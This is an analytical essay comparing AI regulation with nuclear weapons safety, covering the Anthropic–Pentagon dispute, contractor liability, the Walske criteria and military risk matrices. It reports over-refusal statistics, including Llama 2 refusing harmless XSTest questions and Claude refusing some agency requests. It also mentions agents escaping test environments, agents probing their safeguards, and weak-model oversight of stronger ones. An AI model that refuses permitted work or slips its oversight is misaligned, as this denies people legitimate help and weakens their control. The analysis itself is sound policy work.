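Anthropic gave a separate reason for each limit. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a test. On autonomous warfare, its objection was about engineering. Amodei told the department by email that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and he based this on how the models behaved and failed in testing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At the appeal hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer likewise told the judges that a government that finds a model unsuitable can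 choose not to buy it.

### Two rulings on the same facts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each statute has its own route of appeal. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do so and concluded that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. The Pentagon had undermined its own case by considering whether to force Anthropic to supply the technology it called dangerous. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael also emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "we are very close here". The Pentagon also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose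 workings are opaque.

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation in this sense, whatever the supplier's motive. He found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not to punish it for its opinions.

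The two courts also saw the technology differently. Judge Lin treated the limits as contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing once Claude Gov was on a military network. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government dropped its claim to the contrary, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could train its limits into the next model before delivering it, and that a "critical defense system" might then "fail to engage", in words quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He pointed out that Claude had already refused some government requests. One refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model,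 and the California record shows that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of "sabotage" to mean deceptive or hostile acts, and warned that under the majority's reading any contractor with an unwelcome contract term could be officially labelled a security threat. The National Law Review commentary adds that the majority's reasoning could apply to ordinary commercial software, such as a product whose maker can send out updates.

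Both rulings stand because they concern different statutes. The California injunction still blocks the broader measures, while the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

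### A customer that wants fewer limits

With nuclear warheads, the customer is generally the cautious party, since the state writes the safety requirements that the laboratories have to meet. People who want to regulate AI labs like weapons contractors usually assume that the same will be true of AI. But in the dispute with Anthropic, the state wanted to remove limits that the company wanted to keep. A government that relied on its contracts to make AI safe would get only as much safety as its buyers required.

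This argument has a limit, because the Pentagon wanted to decide how to use what it bought, as it does with every aircraft and missile. It was not asking for a weaker safety barrier in the engineer's sense. Lockheed has no say in where an F-35 flies. In that respect the Pentagon was treating Anthropic like a normal contractor, while Anthropic wanted an unusual relationship. But contractors are supposed to give the kind of warning Anthropic gave about autonomous weapons. A manufacturer that knows its product is unreliable in some conditions should tell the buyer, who should then test it in those conditions.

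The Pentagon has reduced its capacity to test weapons independently. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, from 94 government staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. His AI strategy of January 2026 listed testing and certification among the obstacles to using AI quickly and allowed officials to waive requirements not set by statute. Federal law still forbids full production of a major weapon before operational tests, and the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing of those weapons. A general-purpose model used for planning or analysis may fall under neither rule, so its testing depends more on requirements that officials can waive.

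OpenAI's agreement suggests that the Pentagon would accept some limits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. The first two sound like the limits over which Anthropic lost its place. The difference may be who can change them. The contract language that OpenAI published after signing permitted all lawful purposes, and it barred the model from independently directing weapons where law or department policy already required human control. The department could therefore change the weapons limit by changing its policy. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo, which the California court's order quotes from a press report.

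Other parts of the government have asked the labs for more restraint. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials met six companies, including Anthropic, about a voluntary safety accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to announce internal controls to stop models entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Here the government acted more like a regulator than a buyer. It has good reason to separate the two roles, because a buyer under pressure to field a system may give up a safeguard that a regulator would insist on.

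A regulator that wants safeguards inside the model will also have to deal with the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The majority considered how a supplier's training affects the product and set aside the supplier's reasons for it. Under that reasoning, the Pentagon might exclude a lab even when its model refuses a request because another agency requires it to. Congress could prevent this by amending the procurement law to say that a legally required safeguard is not a supply-chain risk.

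### Who pays when the product fails

A contractor's protection from lawsuits also depends on the specification. In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure would have held it shut. An older rule generally bars service members and their families from suing the government for injuries in the course of duty, so he could sue only the manufacturer.

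In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that it knew of and the government did not.

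The majority reasoned that officials must balance safety against military performance, and that the law already protects the government from being sued over such choices. If juries could make contractors pay for the same choices, contractors would pass the cost back to the government in their prices. Without the third condition, a contractor might hide a danger for fear of losing the order.

Suppose an army aviation unit uses a general-purpose model to draft maintenance schedules. The lab sold the model for all lawful uses, and no official specified how it should handle maintenance documents. The model misreads a manufacturer's bulletin and leaves out a gearbox inspection. A mechanic follows the schedule, the gearbox fails on a training flight and the crew die. Their families sue the lab.

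The lab would probably fail the first condition. "All lawful uses" is a permission that doesn't specify how the model should read a bulletin or how often it may miss one. In *Boyle*, the Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number, and they happen to have hatches that open outwards. The government has made no choice about the hatches, so the defence does not apply. A commercial AI model is a stock product in much the same way. Without a precise specification, the lab could hardly meet the second condition either. It might meet the third if it had told the army that the model sometimes skips items in long documents, but the defence requires all three.

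The lab could argue that the Pentagon tested and approved the model. Testing might help the lab if the army had found this particular weakness and gone ahead anyway. In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), another federal appeals court treated the government's decision to reorder a part it knew was defective as approval of the design. A general evaluation in which nobody noticed the weakness would be much less convincing evidence of approval, because no official would have considered the feature that caused the crash. The families would also have to prove that the lab was at fault, and the lab would point to the mechanic and the unit's officers, who should have checked the schedule.

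The result could be different in combat. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims because they arose from combat. If other courts applied that reasoning to AI, a lab would face more liability for a model that produced a faulty maintenance schedule than for one that picked the wrong target in combat.

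The contractor defence therefore transfers to AI only if the state specifies the behaviour it needs in enough detail to test, as it does for other weapons. A lab that wants the protection has a reason to ask for such a specification. An "all lawful uses" clause gives the military more freedom and leaves the lab with more of the legal risk.

### Indemnities and the nuclear bargain

A contractor that cannot rely on the defence can ask for an indemnity, a promise that the government will cover its losses. A 1958 statute, Public Law 85-804, allows the Pentagon to give one for "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks that exceed the contractor's insurance. The indemnity has to be in the contract. Chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange for the Vietnam War, some of them under orders backed by the Defense Production Act, and later paid to settle claims by veterans who said it had made them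 ill. When two of the companies asked the government to repay them, the Supreme Court refused in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) because their contracts contained no such promise. The case is relevant to a lab facing the threat Hegseth made in February 2026, because the Defense Production Act gives a company some defence against liability for obeying an order but does not make the government pay the company's costs.

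Nuclear power has a more complete liability scheme. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor must buy the maximum private insurance available, about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that, the owners' liability ends and Congress decides what else to do. In the worst accidents, the owners give up most of their usual legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

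A separate part of the act covers weapons laboratories, and under it the Energy Department indemnifies the contractors itself. Suing these contractors would mostly move money from one government account to another, so in 1988 Congress also gave the department the power to fine them for breaking its nuclear safety rules. Some non-profit operators were at first exempt from paying these fines.

An AI version of Price-Anderson would need substantial changes. The act applies to a nuclear incident, which inspectors can usually recognise and trace to a site. Harm from an AI model may pass through many users before it reaches a victim, and several companies' models may have contributed. Reactor owners can also share the cost among more than ninety broadly similar plants, whereas there are only a few frontier labs, and each would be insuring rivals whose safety work it cannot see. Under the weapons-laboratory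 version, the Energy Department can bear the whole cost of an accident at Sandia because it owns the site, sets the safety rules and can replace the operator. If it gave an AI lab the same promise today, taxpayers would be insuring a product that the state had neither specified nor approved.

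## Setting how unlikely a catastrophe must be

A specification that officials can test against has to state how safe the product must be. The first American nuclear weapons needed no numerical safety standard because crews kept the nuclear core in a separate capsule and inserted it only in preparation for an attack. A crash in peacetime could set off the conventional explosives but could not cause a nuclear explosion. Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department from 1968, describes this control in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) as "absolute, not probabilistic", except against people who acted deliberately and without authority.

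In the mid-1950s designers began to seal the core inside the explosives at the factory, which made better use of scarce nuclear material. From then on a stored weapon could in principle detonate, and the military had to decide how unlikely that should be. Its earliest limits for sealed weapons ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000.

### Bombs as natural disasters

In 1955 the US Army's Office of Special Weapons Development tried to set a limit on accidental nuclear explosions based on dangers the public already lived with. It calculated what size of nuclear explosion would have done similar damage to the major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years, such as earthquakes, floods and tornadoes. The office reasoned that since the country had survived those disasters, it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*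 gives the resulting peacetime limits. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

| Size of explosion | Acceptable accidents per year | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 1–10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 3,300 years |
| 10–100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years |
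| 1–10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years |

Hellman tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the figures. Each row is about 4.6 times the one above it, which is what one would expect if the area destroyed grows with the two-thirds power of the explosive energy. He was less impressed by the top row. If the Army meant to allow as many deaths as natural disasters cause, which he put at about 500 a year, then an accident expected once in 100,000 years would have to kill

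500 × 100,000 = 50 million people,

or roughly a third of the population at the time. Part of the explanation may lie in the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), the report Hellman was analysing. It notes that the peacetime limits were about a tenth of the real disaster rate, which the Army kept for wartime. That would reduce the implied toll to 5 million, which is conceivable for a bomb of that size near a large city.

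The Special Weapons Project, a military agency, saw a deeper problem with the method. People tend to regard an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, it observed, whereas after a nuclear accident they would blame irresponsible soldiers and scientists. It used the Army's figures anyway because it could find no others, and converted the national limit into a limit for each weapon:

limit per weapon = acceptable accidents per year × years in service ÷ number of weapons.

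For 1,000 of the largest bombs, each in service for ten years, this gives 0.00001 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10 million. The agency recommended that figure for nearly all weapons in storage. It accepted a higher risk for weapons loaded on aircraft because the country had to be able to retaliate. It also guessed that human error would cause about ten times as many accidental detonations as faulty components would, so it allotted the components a tenth of the total risk.

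### One in a million of what?

By the mid-1960s, a typical requirement for a new warhead limited the chance of a premature detonation from component failure to one in a million during storage, transport, handling and maintenance. Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that nobody could tell whether such a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or whether it covered a year or a lifetime. Some agencies assumed that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident in the calculation.

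Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, worried about how the figure would look to the public. If it applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 had a total risk of about

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100,

which nobody in authority could defend. He consulted four people at Sandia and learned that its designers had been aiming for one in a million per accident. On 14 March 1968, less than two months after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, he issued new standard wording. The limits, now known as the Walske criteria, are:

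- In normal conditions, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, it must not exceed one in a million for each accident or exposure.

A related rule covers an explosion that starts at a single point in the weapon's conventional explosive, as it probably would in a crash. The chance that this produces a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must also be below one in a million. The *Nuclear Surety* chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons lists all three limits as requirements for every US weapon. The weapons laboratories check compliance every year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*.

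The figures would mean little without definitions of their terms. A nuclear detonation is a release of nuclear energy equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT. Normal conditions are those after which the weapon must still work, and may include temperatures from −180 to 155 degrees Fahrenheit or a two-inch fall in its container. Abnormal conditions include fires, crashes, lightning and bullets, after which the weapon only has to be safe. An AI rule that set a limit of one in a million without similar definitions would recreate the confusion that Walske had to clear up.

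Stevens works out the national risk under the new limit as 10,000 weapons at one in a billion each, or 1 in 100,000. In fact the stockpile held close to 30,000 weapons in the late 1960s, which gives

30,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 3/100,000.

This covers only normal conditions. Weaver counts more than 30 accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. Thirty accidents, each involving one sealed weapon at the permitted risk of one in a million, would add 3 in 100,000. The criteria therefore kept the national risk low only if the armed forces did not have too many accidents.

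### Given the accident

It may seem odd to leave the chance of an accident out of a safety limit. But suppose that a bomber has a 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing with its bomb in a given year, and the rule sets a limit of one in a million a year on the total risk. A bomb that detonates in one crash out of every thousand would pass:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

If the air force then keeps its bombers in the air around the clock, as it did in the 1960s, and crashes become ten times as common, the same bomb is ten times over the limit, though its designers did nothing wrong and may not know about the new flying schedule. Under Walske's wording, they have to assume the crash happens and make the bomb safe enough to survive it, so nobody can meet the limit by being too optimistic about how often bombers crash.

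AI labs can also lower their estimates of harm by assuming that few of their customers want to make a pathogen, that thieves are unlikely to get into their networks, or that an agent will probably stay inside its test environment. Under a rule in Walske's form, a lab would take the attempt or the escape as given. It would then estimate how likely the remaining safeguards are to fail once a capable person is trying to get round them, or once an agent is already outside, as OpenAI's agents were in July 2026. This form of rule applies to AI almost unchanged, since it depends only on the developer having poor control over what sets off the danger.

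The number is harder to apply to AI. Walske's limits cover malfunctioning components, not a hostile person who obtains the correct arming signal. Stevens writes that the weapons programme handled unauthorised use through threat scenarios, which "cannot meaningfully be defined probabilistically", because the risk depends on who is attacking. Many of the worst AI scenarios involve a malicious user or an agent that looks for gaps in its safeguards. A regulator who demanded a one-in-a-million guarantee against these scenarios would require more of AI labs than the United States requires of its weapons designers.

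Someone also has to decide which accidents the limit covers. The Defense Department's wording refers to "credible" accidents, and Sandia didn't publish its study of accident environments until about two years after Walske issued his limits. For AI, a list of accidents would include ways people could steal weights or misuse a model, and ways a model could escape from a test. It would need frequent revision as models gained new abilities.

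### The Pentagon's matrix

Most military systems have no equivalent of the Walske criteria. Under MIL-STD-882E, their engineers place each hazard in a matrix according to how severe and how likely the harm is. The standard's suggested probabilities are for the lifetime of one item.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
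| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A risk's grade determines how senior the official who accepts it must be. A programme manager may accept lower risks, but serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the head of acquisition. A representative of the people who will use the system must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

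An AI lab could adopt this arrangement without knowing exact probabilities. It would stop a product manager from accepting a danger that the chief executive should consider, and it would leave a signature that investigators could find later. Getting the agreement of those at risk is harder, because the public has no one inside an AI lab to represent it the way the chain of command represents soldiers. A regulator could take that role.

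The scale needs extending, however. The catastrophic column begins at a single death or a loss of $10 million, so a pandemic and a fatal forklift accident belong in the same column. A one-in-two-million chance of killing a million people would be a medium risk, which a programme manager could accept alone. The nuclear programme avoids this problem by having its own limits. A matrix for frontier AI would need further columns for thousands and millions of deaths, and more senior people would need to decide whether to accept those risks.

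MIL-STD-882E also makes an exception for software, and this exception suits AI well. Because the probability of a software function failing is hard to determine and cannot come from historical data, engineers replace it with a measure of how much control the program has over the hazard. The measure ranges from programs with no effect on safety to programs that can cause harm before anyone could step in. The more control a program has and the worse the possible harm, the more thorough the design work and testing must be. Under the same approach, an AI agent that can run commands on a company's servers would need much stricter testing than a chatbot that drafts text for a person to check, even if nobody could say how often either would fail.

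### Who sets the limit

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, made the question "how safe is safe enough?" a subject of research. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits and concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them. Like the Army's method, his infers what people find acceptable from what they have put up with. Both methods share a weakness, because people may put up with a danger they do not know about or cannot avoid. AI would be an imposed risk for most of the people a catastrophe could kill, including those who never use it.

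*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) draws on a different part of Starr's work, his view that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West use "risk tolerance" to mean the amount of risk a society will bear, and "risk threshold" to mean the level above which someone must act. Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm, which later writers turned into separate measures. Individual risk is one person's chance of dying in a year, and societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. A limit on AI catastrophes would mainly be a limit on societal risk.

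The figures they quote from Starr show how easily small probabilities go wrong. For nuclear power he proposed an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year per million people, and a design target of 10⁻⁸. Their footnote equates the target with 0.1 deaths per million, but

10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 = 0.01.

A figure of 0.1 per million would be 10⁻⁷. The quotation describes the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. Hellman gives 527 American deaths a year from weather disasters in recent times, or nearly 2 per million people. A hundredth of that is just under 0.02 per million, or 2 × 10⁻⁸, which suggests that 10⁻⁸ is correct and the conversion is wrong. The same error in a legal limit would change the requirement tenfold.

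Khlaaf and Myers West write that the United States has set its safety thresholds largely through broad democratic deliberation. This fairly describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set goals for power stations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but not how the Walske criteria were set. The regulator published proposals, invited comments, and decided in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the neighbours' existing risk of accidental death. An appointed official set the Walske criteria in a letter that the government declassified only later. For accidents, he adopted the figure that Sandia's engineers said they were already using, and he told the Atomic Energy Commission that, as he understood it, the new standards would not add to the time or cost of developing weapons.

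The laboratory helped set the best-known limit in weapons safety, but the state made it binding, and the laboratory could not relax it when a design ran late. A government could likewise start with the strictest limit that AI labs say they can meet and then take away their power to change it.

### What the labs' thresholds measure

The labs' safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training to create a known biological threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model at this level, and also during development if the model reaches the "Critical" level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar thresholds, called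 critical capability levels.

OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not state an acceptable probability for that harm. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient after advice from an internal group. Two executives could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model, and the framework has no standard for deciding which of them is right.

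Some labs do use numerical limits. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set itself a limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in its tests. A regulator could check this, but it does not measure how likely an answer is to lead to a death, and someone who wants a restricted answer can ask more than 20 times.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the labs of deciding for themselves, in the absence of public limits, how many deaths are acceptable. They object that the frameworks use words such as "catastrophe" and "autonomously" without defining them. They also criticise Google DeepMind for using a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, to help set a target. In their view, a safety case should show that a system meets a target set elsewhere. They want bodies that include civil society, legislators and judges to set the limits, including how many deaths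 society will accept, and they admit that this could take years or decades. Their main concern is military use, and they consider talk of existential risk from AI speculative, but their objection to labs setting the limits applies equally to a lab that takes existential risk seriously.

The usual objection to setting such a limit is that nobody knows how to calculate the risk. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung agree that companies should define acceptable levels of risk, but argue that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide individual cases. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Estimating the risk from biological weapons, for example, would require at least four quantities: how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them would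 succeed only with the model's help, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how many people each attack would kill. No accident statistics exist for any of these, and experts disagree on how they are connected.

The nuclear programme had no useful accident statistics either. Weaver recounts that when Sandia's new safety department examined the Walske criteria, it found that too few weapons had been in accidents to support any calculation. A safety official at one of the laboratories later wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known" (quoted by the National Security Archive, 2022). The engineers kept the limit and used it as a design goal. Because they could not show that existing weapons met it, they burned and crushed components to learn how each one failed, then redesigned the weapons to fail safely.

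A lack of statistics is therefore a weak reason for having no limit. A better reason is that AI researchers have no agreed causal account of how a model's abilities could lead to mass deaths. Sandia's engineers knew that a weapon could not detonate as designed unless electrical energy reached certain parts, so they could look for every route to those parts. Until AI researchers have a comparable account, a regulator could publish a limit on the probability of catastrophe as a goal for designers, and use capability thresholds to decide what a lab must do in each case. The exact figures in the Walske criteria would not transfer to AI.

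### Trinity and the Compton constant

The Manhattan Project faced one possible catastrophe whose probability no one could estimate from past disasters. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that a nuclear bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air in turn, the whole atmosphere might burn. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the question to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon found that some of Teller's assumptions were unrealistic.

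Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument against a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after Trinity, the first nuclear test. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses were greater even when they assumed that nitrogen reacted much more readily than seemed likely. They gave no probability, but concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread through the atmosphere. They still asked for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

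Compton later supplied one. In his memoir of 1956 he recalled insisting that the bomb must never be made without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. But in an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, he said he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this account in 1976 and wrote that ignition was simply impossible. If Compton did apply such a limit, he was accepting for a world of about 2.3 billion people an expected toll of

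2,300,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 ≈ 7,000 deaths,

and hardly any of those people knew that the project existed.

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI labs to make a similar calculation. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark use the term "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI. They tested how well weaker models could supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a hunt for malicious code, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. For a 400-point gap, which in chess gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, they estimated that supervision would succeed 52% of the time in the debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other games. Tegmark told the Guardian in May 2025 that he put the Compton constant above 90%. He said companies had to calculate the percentage,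 and that feeling good about their systems was not enough.

The Trinity physicists could assume the fastest plausible reaction and show that it still lost energy, but experiments with today's models in four games cannot set a similar upper limit on what a future system might do. The estimate based on them also depends heavily on how closely the games resemble real supervision. Other experts give very different figures. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. A legal limit on the Compton constant would be unworkable because a lab could meet it by choosing favourable assumptions. A duty to publish the calculation would be more useful, since outsiders could then challenge the assumptions as Bethe challenged Teller's.

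Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), point out that the true risk has to include the chance that the argument is wrong:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a lab calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion, but the calculation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being badly wrong, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the lab's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Weapons physicists made such a mistake in 1954, when they predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in its fuel would contribute almost nothing. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. A regulator who receives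 a very small risk estimate from a lab should probably spend more time on the argument behind it than on the number.

### Limits per use

The Walske criteria set a limit for each weapon, which works because the number of weapons is small and the government knows it. A popular AI model has far more uses than there are warheads. Suppose a developer promises no more than one dangerous failure per million user-weeks, meaning one person using the model for one week. With 1.2 billion weekly users, it would keep its promise and still have

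1,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,200 failures a week.

To have only one a year, it would need a failure rate of about one in 62 billion user-weeks.

Industrial safety standards have the same problem when applied to AI. Khlaaf and Myers West give Safety Integrity Levels as an example of a proper numerical threshold. At the strictest level, a protective system may fail in 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 of the cases where it has to act. That is very safe for an emergency shutdown that a chemical plant needs once a year. But a filter that had to stop a million dangerous requests a week could meet the same standard and let through 10 to 100 of them each week.

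Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures, but many of those failures may happen close together. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a prompt that defeats the safeguards for one user will often work for others. If someone posts it online, a failure rate that had been stable for months can rise sharply within a day. Warheads of the same type can share a design flaw too, but it would take a separate accident to set off each one.

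For these reasons, a limit per use is a poor place to start. The Special Weapons Project's 1957 method suits AI better, though its comparison with earthquakes does not. It started with the number of accidents the country could accept in a year and divided that among the weapons. A regulator could likewise start with the total harm it will accept from a model and divide that by the expected number of uses. If the number of uses doubled, the lab would have to halve its failure rate to stay within the limit.

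## Designing barriers that fail safely

Once someone has set a limit on accidents, engineers have to build a system that stays within it. In a nuclear weapon, preventing accidental detonation conflicts with making sure the weapon works when needed. It must always detonate when the president orders it to, and never otherwise. Weaver calls this the "always/never" problem.

Suppose a warhead has three switches in a row, all of which must close before it can fire. In an accident, each one closes by mistake 1 time in 1,000. When the crew gives a proper order, each one sticks 1 time in 200. If these failures are unrelated, the chance of a detonation in an accident is

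1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion,

and the chance that the weapon works when ordered is

0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 98.5%.

With a single switch, the weapon would have worked 99.5% of the time, so the two extra switches triple the number of duds. The US Army objected for this reason when Sandia proposed an additional safety device for missile warheads in the late 1950s. Even in the 1980s, Weaver writes, improvements that engineers considered urgent could wait years or decades for military approval and money from Congress.

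AI labs have a similar problem. A general-purpose model should help with every legitimate request and refuse every dangerous one, but safeguards that block a larger share of dangerous requests tend to block more harmless ones too. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python program. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright.

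Better engineering can reduce the conflict between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters on a model's inputs and outputs. The filters cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Running the model cost about 24% more. An earlier version had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by invited testers, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

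The AI problem is harder in one respect, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may send a model exactly the same question, whereas an order to fire a warhead is clearly different from an order to leave it alone. Commercial pressure also favours answering, because customers complain about unnecessary refusals every day, while a dangerous answer may go unnoticed.

### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed during an airborne alert flight. The aircraft broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about 4 megatons, fell out.

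The first bomb's parachute opened, and it landed with little damage. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review that explains how close it came to detonating. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that the crew would normally remove only before an attack. The bomb then went through its normal attack sequence, because falling from a disintegrating bomber is physically much like being dropped on a target. When it hit the ground, it sent the signal to fire. A switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe" and blocked the signal.

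Sandia engineer Parker Jones wrote in a 1969 memo that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed to protect it, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, one engineer remarks that some people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed. According to the film, switches of this kind had also operated by accident in about 30 other incidents.

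Michael Maggelet, who co-wrote a book on declassified accident records, rejects the claim that the Goldsboro accident was a near miss. In *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation* (2013), he argues that three safety switches still protected the first bomb, and that the crew would have had to complete at least 19 steps to arm and drop it. He wrote this before Jones's memo became public, but later said that the facts did not support the memo. He added that in the other incidents only the switch had moved, and no bomb had been ready to fire.

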